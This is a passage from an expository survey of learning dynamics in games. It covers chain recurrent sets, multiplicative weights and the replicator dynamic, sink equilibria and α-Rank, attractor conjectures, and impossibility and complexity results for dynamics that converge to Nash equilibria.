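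In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung independently proved the drift for constant step sizes. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and no step size exceeds ¼, the summed divergence rises at every update unless the players are at equilibrium. If the players use different step sizes, each player's divergence is divided by that player's step size before summing. For any δ > 0, there is a time after which at least one strategy always has a probability below δ.

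The strategy need not be the same each time. For two-player games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, Cheung shows that with small enough steps, at least two probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover to above a fixed level. The divergence does not help describe this motion in more detail because it is infinite everywhere on the boundary, as *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) notes.

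This drift changes the chain recurrent set. In Matching Pennies, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is continuous on the whole square. Under multiplicative weights with a fixed step of at most ¼, it strictly decreases at every state except the equilibrium, where it is 1/16, and the boundary, where it is 0. Since the set of these two values contains no interval, no other state can be chain recurrent. The boundary is a single component, because play along its edges cycles through the four corners and Bob can nudge Alice past each one. The equilibrium is the only other component, and nearby paths move away from it.

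The chain recurrent set is therefore the whole square for the replicator dynamic, but only the boundary and one point for multiplicative weights, however small the fixed step. Under the goal criterion, the replicator dynamic's goal would be the whole square, from which we learn nothing about the players. For almost every starting state, the goal of multiplicative weights would be the boundary, where at least one player always shows the same side of the coin, even though neither player is trying to become so predictable.

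A similar gap can occur in games where the players' incentives align. Papadimitriou and Piliouras cite a result that multiplicative weights with large steps can be chaotic even in a coordination game with two players and two strategies each, although the replicator dynamic always converges in such a game.

In 2022, Papadimitriou and Piliouras themselves wrote, with two co-authors, that the chain recurrent set is ultimately not the right tool for analysing learning in games, because small changes to the dynamics can change it too much (Milionis et al.). Learning rules describe players only roughly, so a good solution concept should not depend on the rules' fine details. The four researchers recommend *Morse decompositions*, which divide the recurrent behaviour more coarsely, into invariant sets with a partial order. Every path outside these sets runs from one of them to a lower one.

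### Whether "anything can happen" is a prediction

In *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, Biggar and Shames (2022) set three tests for a solution concept: almost every state should converge to it and remain there, every game should have one, and a computer should be able to find it efficiently. They note in a footnote that the whole strategy space passes all three tests but is not very enlightening. It seems to predict nothing, because it includes every possible state. They therefore look for the smallest set that passes.

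In the drivers' game, this demand removes the three unstable components. In Matching Pennies, it removes nothing if small errors are possible, because Bob can lead Alice out of any smaller region.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras take the size of the chain recurrent set to indicate how predictable learning is, with smaller sets meaning more predictable learning. They find large sets where the players' interests strongly conflict and small ones where their interests align, and they infer that learning is fundamentally easier in collaborative settings.

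This is a good reply for comparisons between games. The theorem about Matching Pennies shows that arbitrarily small errors can take the players from any state to any other. This is false in the drivers' game, so the theorem shows more than that the players stay within the square, which is true of any game with two players and two strategies each.

But the reply is weaker as a description of what happens in a single game, because chain recurrence puts no limit on how long Bob may take. Papadimitriou and Piliouras note that in Matching Pennies he needs on the order of 1/ε pushes to get from a pure profile to the equilibrium. With rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, typical of ordinary computer arithmetic, he would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ pushes to move Alice from (0.8, 0.5) to the equilibrium. Random errors would take far longer, since they mostly cancel out. Even with errors as large as 0.01, moving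 her that far would take on the order of a thousand random errors, compared with 31 pushes by Bob.

Until errors build up, the conserved divergence can give a fairly sharp prediction. Papadimitriou and Piliouras simulate Rock–Paper–Scissors from a state where one player's probabilities are 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38 and the other's are 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. The summed divergence from the equilibrium is about 0.006, and while it stays at that value, no probability can move more than about 0.06 from ⅓. The chain recurrent set does not reflect this limit, because it includes every state that errors could reach given unlimited time.

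Biggar and Shames accept that behaviour is "essentially unpredictable" in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. They defend attractors as the strongest long-run prediction consistent with reliable computation. On this view, a more precise answer for Matching Pennies would require knowing the starting state and bounding the accumulated error, and the outcome of a game should not depend on either.

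Finding the set is also a practical problem. According to *Swim till You Sink* (2024), a general dynamical system can have infinitely many chain components, with no limit on their complexity. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore looked for a finite object, computable from the payoffs, that could stand in for the stable components.

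## From chain components to a finite graph of preferences, 2018 to 2026

### Components that nothing leaves

Papadimitriou and Piliouras single out the stable components using the partial order that chains define. A *sink chain component* has nothing below it in this order, which means Bob cannot lead Alice from it to any other component if his errors must be arbitrarily small. The sinks of the drivers' game are the two conventions, and the only sink of Matching Pennies is the whole square.

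Biggar and Shames warn that sink chain components need not exist in general, because the order can be infinite, but Conley's theorem guarantees at least one on a compact space. A complete Lyapunov function g takes its lowest value at some chain recurrent state. No chains can lead out of that state's component, because g would have to be lower on any other component they reached.

A sink can fail to attract any other state. Suppose that on the interval from 0 to 1, the states 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ... are fixed and all others move left. With small nudges, Bob can lead Alice from 1 down to ½, then to ⅓, and so on to 0. The only sink is {0}, but without nudges no path from another state approaches 0, because each one ends at the next fixed state on its left. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, therefore look for sinks that are also attractors.

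Biggar and Shames proved that such endless staircases cannot occur under the replicator dynamic. Their proof uses a finite graph that Papadimitriou and Piliouras had proposed as a stand-in for the sinks.

### The preference graph of a small game

The *preference graph* has one node for each pure profile. An arrow joins any two profiles that differ only in one player's strategy, and it points to the profile that player prefers. If the player is indifferent, arrows run both ways. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of profiles in which following arrows can lead from any profile to any other, but never out of the set. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the concept in 2005 to study the inefficiency of selfish play.

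Every game has at least one sink equilibrium, because play cannot keep moving to new parts of a finite graph forever. A computer can find them all in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table. In a game without ties, the sink equilibria that consist of a single profile are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

Suppose we add a third strategy to Matching Pennies, staying away. If both players stay away, they get 0 each, and if only one stays away, they both lose 2. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

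| First player | Second: heads | Second: tails | Second: away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Away | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The four profiles in which both players turn up form a cycle of arrows, as in the original game. No arrow leaves the cycle, because a player who stays away alone gets −2, which is worse than losing a penny. No arrow leaves the profile in which both stay away either, because a player who turns up alone also gets −2. The game therefore has two sink equilibria. Arrows lead to both of them from each of the other four profiles, in which only one player turns up. The player who turned up would gain by staying away, and the absent player would gain by turning up with either side of the coin.

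A *Markov–Conley chain* is a random walk on a sink equilibrium. Omidshafiei and colleagues give every strict improvement the same probability and moves between tied profiles a smaller probability. Otherwise, the walk stays where it is. In the example, the walk on the cycle spends a quarter of its time at each profile, and the walk on the other sink equilibrium stays at its only profile.

The graph can also show how likely each sink equilibrium is. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim and colleagues compute the probability distribution over sink equilibria that results from a given distribution over starting profiles. If all the starting profiles are pure, they calculate how likely a random walk is to enter each sink equilibrium, where it stops. If the starting profiles can be mixed, they sample starting points and simulate a noisy version of the replicator dynamic.

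Suppose a walk in the example starts at one of the nine pure profiles, chosen at random, and each strict improvement is equally likely. If it starts where only one player turns up, two of the three improvements lead to the cycle. The overall probability of ending in the cycle is therefore 4/9 + (4/9)(2/3) = 20/27, or about 74%. Choosing a player at random first, and then one of that player's improvements, lowers the probability to 67%. The graph determines where such walks can end, but the probabilities also depend on how each improvement is chosen.

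### Ranking game-playing agents

Rating agents by a single measure of strength works badly when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. α-Rank, the method of Omidshafiei and colleagues, treats whole agents as strategies in a game and ranks them by how often an evolutionary process uses them. In Go, for example, the strategies can be versions of AlphaGo with different components, and the payoffs are the rates at which they beat each other.

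The process has one population of m individuals for each role in the game. Normally, everyone in a population uses the same agent. Very rarely, one individual switches to a different agent at random. Individuals then compare payoffs and tend to copy those who do better, until the new agent has either taken over its population or died out. If the new agent's payoff exceeds the old one's by d, it takes over with probability

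(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd)),

or 1/m if d is zero. The parameter α controls how strongly payoffs influence copying. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, an agent that is better by 1 takes over with probability 9.6%, an equally good one with 2%, and one that is worse by 1 with 0.07%. With α = 1, the first figure rises to 63% and the last falls to about 3 × 10⁻²².

The method has four steps:

1. Fill in the payoff table from recorded or simulated matches.
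2. Calculate the probability of moving from each profile to each neighbouring one. This is the takeover probability divided by the number of switches that are possible from a profile.
3. Find the long-run share of time that the process spends at each profile.
4. Rank the agents by these shares.

In the limit of infinite α, the process follows only the arrows of the preference graph and becomes a Markov–Conley chain within each sink equilibrium. It then cannot move from one sink equilibrium to another, so the long-run shares would depend on where it started. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore keep α finite, so that the process occasionally moves against an arrow and the shares are unique. They increase α until the ranking stops changing.

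In Rock–Paper–Scissors, each strategy gets a share of one third. In Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to go out together but disagree over whether to see an opera or a film, the two profiles in which they go together get about half each. The paper also applies the method to AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, simulated football players and poker agents. The method's running time grows polynomially with the number of pure profiles, whereas plots of the replicator dynamic are practical only for three or four strategies.

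A profile can have a high share even if learners are unlikely to arrive at it. In the game with the option of staying away, a walk from a random profile usually ends in the cycle, but for large α, α-Rank gives almost the entire share to the profile where both players stay away. To leave that profile, a population has to adopt a strategy that lowers its payoff by 2. To leave the cycle, whichever player is currently losing has to accept a loss of only 1. With 50 individuals and α = 1, a change that lowers the payoff by 1 is about 10²¹ times as likely as one that lowers it by 2, so the process is far more likely to leave the cycle than to return to it. The ranking thus depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

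Omidshafiei and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that a sink chain component of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium if the component is also an attractor. They do not show that each such component contains only one sink equilibrium, or that every sink equilibrium has its own attractor.

### What every attractor contains

Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains a sink equilibrium. Their proof works through successively smaller games. In suitable coordinates, the dynamic preserves the volume of any set of fully mixed profiles. A region of such profiles therefore cannot shrink onto an attractor, so every attractor contains points on the boundary of the strategy space, where some player leaves a strategy unused.

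Each face of the boundary is the strategy space of a smaller game without the unused strategies, and the dynamic on the face is the same as in that game. The part of the attractor within the face is an attractor of the smaller game, so the argument applies again, and repeating it leads to a pure profile in the attractor. On an edge between two pure profiles, only one player mixes, and the motion follows the arrow. An attractor that contains the start of an arrow must therefore contain its end, and following the arrows eventually leads to a sink equilibrium.

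Two different minimal attractors cannot overlap, and each contains at least one sink equilibrium. A finite game has finitely many sink equilibria, so it also has finitely many minimal attractors. Replicator flows differ in this way from typical homeomorphisms, in which every attractor contains a smaller one.

Biggar and Shames also found mixed profiles that an attractor must include. The *content* of a sink equilibrium is the set of mixed profiles that can only produce outcomes in the sink equilibrium. For the cycle in the example, it is the whole square of mixtures of heads and tails. For the six-profile cycle in Shapley's game, it is only the six edges that join neighbouring profiles, because if both players mixed, the outcome would sometimes fall outside the cycle. The content always lies within a single chain component. If every profile of a game can be reached from every other by following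 arrows, then every mixed profile is chain recurrent, whatever the sizes of the payoffs.

These results led Biggar and Shames to two conjectures. The weaker one was that attractors and sink equilibria correspond one to one. The stronger one was that the minimal attractors are exactly the contents of the sink equilibria. They proved the stronger conjecture for any sink equilibrium that is a *subgame*, meaning it consists of all combinations of certain strategies for each player. This covers the two sink equilibria in the example, as well as pure Nash equilibria in games without ties. They later proved the stronger conjecture for two-player zero-sum games in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*.

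If the stronger conjecture had held for all games, one could determine where learning ends from each player's ranking of the outcomes, without knowing how much any player prefers one outcome to another.

### A path that the graph does not contain

In 2025, Biggar and Papadimitriou refuted both conjectures. Their three-player counterexample contains a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Everyone gets 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and 0 otherwise.

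A single change of strategy switches the number of ones between even and odd, so every arrow leads from an even profile to an odd one. Arrows lead from 000 to 100, 010 and 001, and no arrows leave those three. The graph therefore has no path from 000 to 111, although 111 is also odd.

Now let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities with which the players choose 1. For the first player, the replicator equation is

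dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃),

and the other two equations have the same form. If all three probabilities are equal at the start, they stay equal by symmetry. Their common value w satisfies

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)².

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when w is 0, ½ or 1. A state that starts just above 0 rises towards ½, and one that starts just above ½ rises towards 1. So one path leads from 000 to the centre of the cube, and another from the centre to 111.

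An attractor that contains 000 must contain both paths. States on the first path that are close enough to 000 lie in the attractor's trapping region. If we follow them backwards in time, they converge to 000 without leaving that region, so they belong to the attractor. The attractor also contains the rest of the path because it is invariant, and the centre because it is closed. The same argument, starting from the centre, shows that it contains the second path and 111.

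The small game alone does not refute the conjecture, because 000 is not in a sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou therefore give two of the players a third strategy each. The new strategies add improvements that lead from 100, 010 and 001 back to 000, but none that lead to 111. The profiles 000 and 111 now belong to different sink equilibria. Nothing changes in the original cube, where nobody uses the new strategies, so any attractor that contains 000 still contains 111, and the two sink equilibria share one attractor.

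Biggar and Papadimitriou call a profile like 000 a *local source*. It belongs to the content of a sink equilibrium, but in some subgame that extends beyond this content, each player would gain by switching to any strategy in the subgame that they are not already using. A local source can also be mixed, in which case all the strategies a player uses must earn that player the same payoff. They prove that if a sink equilibrium has a local source, its content is not an attractor.

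Two-player games have no counterpart to this cube. If no arrow enters (i, j) and none leaves (k, l), the first player can improve by switching from i to k, and the second can then improve by switching from j to l. Biggar and Papadimitriou refute the weaker conjecture for two players by linking several small games so that paths lead from one sink equilibrium through three mixed fixed points to another sink equilibrium. Two of these links exist only when the payoffs have suitable sizes.

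### Conditions that make the content an attractor

For some kinds of sink equilibrium, the graph alone determines the attractor. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) extends the result about subgames to all "follow the regularized leader" learning rules. The paper also considers games in which some sequence of improvements leads from every profile to a pure Nash equilibrium. If such a game has no ties, its minimal attractors under the replicator dynamic are exactly its pure Nash equilibria. The paper cites a finding that when there are many players with few strategies each, nearly all games with a pure Nash equilibrium have such a sequence from every profile.

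In other cases one has to compare the sizes of gains and losses. Let H be a set of pure profiles that no arrow leaves, and let W be the probability that the players' current mixture produces an outcome outside H. To see when W falls, take a profile β in H and a profile α outside it, and let

Φ(β, α) = Σ (uᵢ(player i switches to their strategy in α) − uᵢ(β)).

The sum runs over the players, each of whom switches alone while the others stay at β. Under the replicator dynamic, the relative growth rate of α's probability is the average of Φ(β, α) over the outcomes β that the current mixture can produce. Near the content of H, almost all of these outcomes are in H. Abbadi and colleagues call H *resilient to aggregate deviations* if Φ(β, α) is never positive for β in H and α outside it. They prove that the content of H is then an attractor, and that W falls along every path that starts near but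 outside it.

So in these games, the function that falls as learning approaches the attractor has a plain meaning, unlike Conley's g. The condition is easy to check from the payoff table, but it is not necessary, since some subgames with no arrows leading out are attractors even though they fail it.

For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou had already shown that the comparisons can be restricted to *cavities*, which are two-by-two subgames with exactly three profiles in the sink equilibrium. In each cavity, α is the fourth profile and β is the one diagonally opposite it. They call a sink equilibrium *pseudoconvex* if Φ(β, α) is not positive in any cavity, and prove that the content of a pseudoconvex sink equilibrium is an attractor. All sink equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are pseudoconvex.

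In Shapley's game, each cavity contains three successive profiles of the cycle. From the middle profile, one player gains by moving forward, and the other loses by moving back. The test requires the gain to be no larger than the loss, so no step of the cycle can bring a larger gain than the step before it. Because the steps form a loop, all six gains must be equal. They are equal in the standard version of the game, but a slight change to one payoff can break the condition.

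The cycle nevertheless remains an attractor. In 2026, Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the content of every cycle that is itself a sink equilibrium is an attractor, whatever the number of players and the sizes of the gains. The proof tracks the total that each strategy would have earned so far. Under the replicator dynamic, players choose strategies with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these totals. Once the totals are far apart, each player almost always uses the strategy with the highest total and switches when another strategy catches up.

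Suppose the payoffs in Shapley's game are 0, 1 and 2, and each step of the cycle gains 1. If Tₙ is the length of the n-th visit to a profile, then for players who always use the strategy with the highest total,

Tₙ = 2Tₙ₋₁ + Tₙ₋₂ + Tₙ₋₃.

So each visit eventually lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before. The totals keep drifting further apart, and under the replicator dynamic the players' mixtures get closer and closer to the six edges. In Matching Pennies, the same calculation gives visits that do not lengthen from lap to lap, which fits the replicator dynamic's closed loops in that game.

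For a general periodic sequence of profiles, the calculation gives a matrix that maps the totals at the start of a lap to the totals at the end. The matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors determine whether the sequence is stable, and the test runs in time polynomial in the length of the sequence. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sequence is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics.

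### The same preferences with a different attractor

Abbadi and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the size of one payoff makes a sink equilibrium's content unstable. The first player chooses front or back, the second left or right, and the third top or bottom. The eight pure profiles are the corners of a cube, and all of them except back–left–bottom form a sink equilibrium. Its content is the cube's front, right and top faces, which are the three that do not touch the excluded corner.

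When the third player chooses top, the other two play a version of Matching Pennies, and their strategies circle the centre of the top face. The table shows what the third player would gain by switching from top to bottom.

| Choices of the other two | Gain from switching to bottom |
|---|---|
| Front, left | 10 |
| Front, right | 0 |
| Back, left | −1 |
| Back, right | −1 |

At the centre of the top face, the other two players choose each combination with probability ¼, so the third player gains 2 on average by switching to bottom. If learning starts just below the centre, the other two players hardly move at first, while the probability of bottom grows roughly like e²ᵗ under the replicator dynamic. The state leaves the neighbourhood of the three faces, however close to the top face it started. Abbadi and colleagues prove that the content is unstable under every rule they consider in the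 "regularized leader" family.

Suppose we reduce only the third player's payoff at front–left–bottom, so that the gain of 10 becomes 1. The third player still prefers bottom there, so every arrow in the preference graph points the same way as before. But at the centre of the top face, switching to bottom now lowers the third player's average payoff by ¼. To apply the condition of Abbadi and colleagues, we add up the players' gains from switching towards back–left–bottom. For the seven profiles of the sink equilibrium, the sums now range from −2 to 0. Since none is positive, the three faces are an attractor under the replicator dynamic.

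With the gain of 10, the smallest attractor that contains the sink equilibrium extends beyond the three faces into the cube. It does not fill the cube, because all paths near the excluded corner move away from it. The sink equilibrium still has its own attractor, as the weaker conjecture predicted, but the graph does not determine how far this attractor extends.

The order of the players' preferences therefore limits where joint learning can end but does not determine it. Any attractor must contain a sink equilibrium together with its content, and what else it contains can depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Under the goal criterion, two groups of learners who rank all outcomes identically could have different goals. Abbadi and colleagues point out that when designers translate a ranking into numerical rewards, different numbers for the same ranking can lead to very different long-run behaviour.

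In the version with the gain of 10, the centre of the top face is a mixed local source, while none of the seven pure profiles is a local source. A test for stability therefore has to cover mixed profiles as well as pure ones. It is less clear whether checking for both kinds of local source would be enough. Biggar and Papadimitriou state in the abstract of their 2025 paper that the absence of local sources does not guarantee a one-to-one match, but in the closing section they ask whether every sink equilibrium that is not stable must contain a local source. Abbadi and colleagues described the conjecture that every such equilibrium does as still open in August 2026. A proof would identify the cause of every failure of stability, although Biggar and Papadimitriou warn that it can be very hard to find a local source or establish that there is none.

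## Whether learning can have the Nash equilibria as its target, 2012 to 2026

The replicator dynamic and multiplicative weights fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games, but another learning rule might reach one in every game. Nash's existence proof uses a rule, now known as the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, whose fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria. But in some games, play under this rule cycles without ever reaching an equilibrium, so having the right fixed points is not enough. A stricter requirement is that the chain recurrent set be exactly the set of Nash equilibria, so that no other state could persist, even with Bob's help.

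In 2012, Benaïm and colleagues claimed that no rule meets this demand in every game. Their claim covers all rules under which players at a Nash equilibrium can stay there, including rules like best-response dynamics that allow several directions of movement. Under these rules, every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point and therefore chain recurrent, but according to the claim, other states must also be chain recurrent in at least one game. They only sketched a proof, and it relied on two other papers, one of which seems never to have been published.

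Milionis and colleagues gave a complete proof in a 2022 preprint. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) then restated the result in terms of Lyapunov functions.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Both the sketch and the proof use a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. Two players each choose A, B or C. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

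| First player | Second: A | Second: B | Second: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, A is never worse than B or C, though it is often no better. Let x and y be the two players' mixed strategies, with x_A the probability that the first player chooses A, and so on. If the first player switches entirely to A, the expected gain is

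2x_B y_A + x_C y_C,

and for the second player it is 2y_B x_A + y_C x_C. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both gains are zero, which means that x_B y_A, x_A y_B and x_C y_C must all be zero.

Six pure profiles satisfy this condition: AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA, where the first letter is the first player's choice. Each profile differs from the next in only one player's choice, and the last also differs from the first in only one. If that player mixes the two choices, the result is still an equilibrium. There are no other equilibria, so the equilibria form a closed six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed profiles.

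### Holes and the Conley index

Conley's 1978 book also introduced an index that describes the shape of an attractor's surroundings. The index records the holes in a trapping region around the attractor. The formal version uses homology, a branch of algebra that counts a shape's separate pieces, the loops in it that cannot shrink to a point, the hollow spaces it encloses, and so on in higher dimensions.

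All trapping regions of an attractor give the same index. If one lies inside another, the flow eventually carries the larger continuously into the smaller, so the two must have matching holes.

Suppose a fixed point at the centre of a disc repels all nearby paths, and every other path approaches a periodic orbit around it. A ring containing the orbit is a trapping region with one hole, while the disc has none. The disc therefore cannot shrink onto the orbit, so at least one point must never approach it, in this case the fixed point. In general, if an attractor's index differs from that of the whole space, its dual repeller cannot be empty.

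The 2023 paper defines a rule as *Nash-convergent* for a game if some continuous function V strictly decreases along every path outside the Nash equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of the equilibrium set. It proves that the Kohlberg–Mertens game has no Nash-convergent rule, in continuous or discrete time, that leaves every equilibrium fixed.

To see why, suppose there were such a rule. V strictly falls everywhere off the loop, so the loop must contain its lowest value, which we can set to 0. For any λ > 0, the states where V is at most λ form a trapping region for the loop. When λ is large, this region is the entire strategy space, which has no holes, but when λ is small, it is a thin tube around the loop, which has one hole. Both are trapping regions of the same attractor, so they should have the same index.

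We can picture the contradiction using a rubber sheet stretched across the loop, with every point of the sheet moving according to the rule. Since V falls by at least a fixed amount per unit of time outside the tube, the whole sheet is inside the tube after a finite time. Its edge is still on the loop, because equilibria don't move. The sheet would then fill the loop without leaving the tube or tearing, which is impossible, just as a sheet attached all the way round a wheel cannot fit inside the tyre.

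If a rule makes the loop an attractor, there must therefore be a repeller elsewhere. The 2022 preprint shows that this repeller has the same index as a fixed point from which paths escape in two independent directions. For reversible flows, it also shows that the repeller contains a fixed point, where the players don't change strategy even though at least one of them would gain by doing so.

The theorem also implies the original claim about chain recurrence, because if the chain recurrent set were exactly the loop, Conley's complete Lyapunov function would serve as V.

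Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had shown in 2003 that learning can fail to reach equilibrium when each player knows only their own payoffs. The theorem applies even to learning rules that use complete knowledge of the game.

### Every path can still end at an equilibrium

The theorem does not prevent each path from ending at a Nash equilibrium. Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam independently raised an example that seems at first to contradict it. On the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, consider the flow

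dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = 1 − x² − y².

All points on the disc's edge are fixed, and all others move straight up and approach the edge. Place a copy of this disc in the strategy space so that its edge is the loop of equilibria, and let all states outside move towards the disc. Every path then converges to an equilibrium.

This flow behaves like Conley's square. Bob can lead Alice along the fixed edge from the top back to the bottom, so the whole disc is chain recurrent.

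On the disc, −y falls strictly along every path that moves. But it is 1 at the bottom of the loop and −1 at the top, so it is not constant on the set of equilibria. The definition of Nash convergence requires it to be constant there. The goal criterion, as worded, does not, so it would count the loop as the goal of this flow on the disc. Adding the requirement would make the criterion more selective, and then no rule of the kind the theorem covers could have the Nash equilibria of this game as its goal.

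The theorem covers only rules in which the current profile alone determines the next one. Milionis and colleagues note that a trivial random rule can avoid the impossibility result. If players keep jumping to a mixed profile chosen uniformly at random, they eventually come as close to an equilibrium as one likes, although this can take exponentially long. If players have memory, the state has to include what they remember, and the impossibility result holds only under further assumptions.

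### Approximate equilibria

A weaker target is the set of *ε-approximate equilibria*, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. For small ε, this set in the Kohlberg–Mertens game is a thickened loop, which still has a hole, so the same argument applies.

To compare ε across games, Milionis and colleagues rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. They find numerically that the hole persists up to at least ε = 0.09 and closes below 0.12. Since the payoffs in the table range from −2 to 1, an ε of 0.09 is a gain of 0.27 in the table's units. For comparison, when both players choose all three strategies equally often, each could gain ⅓ by switching to A, or about 0.11 after rescaling.

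The result for approximate equilibria also holds for nearby games. If we change all 18 payoffs in the table slightly, the new game's ε/2-approximate equilibria include the entire original loop and lie within the original game's ε-approximate equilibria, so they still surround a hole. These games have positive measure, meaning that a game with randomly chosen payoffs has a positive probability of being one of them.

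However, this version makes the stronger assumption that the rule has players stop at every approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than ε. It therefore does not exclude a rule that passes through approximate equilibria on its way to an exact one.

### Walking straight to a chosen equilibrium

The result for exact equilibria depends on ties in the payoffs of the Kohlberg–Mertens game. These ties give some mixed profiles more best responses than usual, which makes the game *degenerate*. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and a nondegenerate game has a finite, odd number of Nash equilibria, so each one is isolated.

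For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a Nash-convergent rule. They choose one equilibrium z, and from every other profile the players move in a straight line towards it, at a speed proportional to the sum of what each could gain by switching to a best response. The players therefore come to rest at z or at any other equilibrium on the way. The squared distance to z is a Lyapunov function, and the chain recurrent set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria.

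In the drivers' game, if z is "both keep left" and the drivers currently keep left with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the rule moves both towards keeping left, although each would do better to keep right. Their expected payoff falls from 0.74 to about 0.5 before it rises to 1. If the two probabilities are equal and greater than 0 but less than ½, the drivers stop at the mixed equilibrium (½, ½). If both drivers always keep right, they continue to do so.

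This rule has the Nash equilibria as its target in as strong a sense as Conley's theorem allows, but it is not a convincing model of learning. Someone has to find z before the players can start, and players may have to act against their own interests along the way. Milionis and colleagues conjectured that a computation this hard is unavoidable. They also suspected that the problem is even harder if players must move in directions that raise their own payoffs whenever possible.

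### How hard such rules are to compute

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) study this difficulty in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*. They distinguish rules under which every path ends at an equilibrium from rules that also have a Lyapunov function. They call a rule *locally tractable* if, for any game and any mixed profile, an algorithm can compute the next move in polynomial time, that is, in time at most a fixed power of the length of the game's description.

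Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, but this alone does not rule out a locally tractable rule that converges to one. Each move could be easy to compute while the number of moves is astronomical. The results therefore have to relate local moves to distant end points, and they use the following classes of problems:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
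- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time.
- **RP** contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, if it never answers "yes" wrongly and answers "no" wrongly at most half the time.
- **PPAD** contains the search problems that reduce to finding another end of a line in a huge graph, given one end. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest of these.
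- **PLS** contains the search problems that reduce to finding a place where step-by-step improvement gets stuck.
- **CLS** contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS.

Most researchers expect that P ≠ PPAD, that NP ≠ RP and that PPAD ≠ CLS. Biggar and colleagues show that if any of three kinds of locally tractable rule existed for all nondegenerate games, one of these beliefs would be false.

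The first case is the rule that moves straight to a chosen equilibrium, where a single move reveals the target. If the drivers are at (0.2, 0.3) and the rule moves them in the direction (0.8, 0.7), they are on a line that leads to (1, 1). Using this in general requires a fast way to find an equilibrium on a given line.

For two-player games, Ruta Mehta found a method for finding equilibria on a line. It first converts the game into a symmetric one with payoff matrix A, in which a strategy z is an equilibrium if no component of Az exceeds zᵀAz. On a line, a single number λ determines z, so each of these conditions is a quadratic inequality in λ. Sorting the roots of these quadratics gives the values of λ that satisfy all of them. Biggar and colleagues extend the search to more players and to subspaces of slowly growing dimension, and show that it becomes NP-hard if the dimension grows much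 faster. With the method for lines, one call to a locally tractable straight-line rule would be enough to find an equilibrium in polynomial time, which would imply P = PPAD.

The second family of rules gives several equilibria their own regions. To construct such a rule, one chooses a line on which the equilibria project to different points, numbers them in order along it, and places a wall through each even-numbered equilibrium at right angles to the line. Since the number of equilibria is odd, this leaves one odd-numbered equilibrium in each compartment. States on a wall move to the equilibrium there. States inside a compartment move towards its equilibrium, but their direction is blended with the motion on the nearest wall to keep the rule continuous.

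In the drivers' game, the only wall is the line x + y = 1. States on the line go to the mixed equilibrium, and states on either side go to the convention on that side. The replicator dynamic divides the square the same way.

A game with only one equilibrium has no walls, and every state moves straight towards that equilibrium. If there are more, the blending bends the motion, so that from almost every state the direction misses all the equilibria. A test for uniqueness is therefore to pick a random state, compute its move, and check whether an equilibrium lies on the resulting line. The test would almost certainly give the right answer, and deciding uniqueness is NP-hard, so a locally tractable rule of this kind for all games would imply NP = RP.

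### If the Lyapunov function is also easy to compute

The third result makes no assumption about the route that players take. Suppose that for every nondegenerate game there is a locally tractable rule, together with a Lyapunov function L that strictly falls except at the equilibria, and that an algorithm can also compute L in polynomial time. Biggar and colleagues prove that PPAD would then equal CLS. In outline, the proof turns learning into a local search:

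1. Lay a fine grid over the mixed profiles. It can have exponentially many points, but a modest number of digits is enough to write down each one.
2. From a grid point x, compute the rule's next state and round it to the nearest grid point x′. If L(x′) is lower than L(x), move to x′. Otherwise stop.
3. Since L falls at every move, the search never returns to a point and must stop somewhere. If the grid is fine enough, rounding can cancel the fall in L only close to an equilibrium. (This requires that L does not fall too slowly elsewhere.) The search therefore stops at an approximate equilibrium.
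4. Finding a Nash equilibrium is thus a problem in PLS. Every problem in PPAD reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium, so all of PPAD lies within PLS, and PPAD equals CLS.

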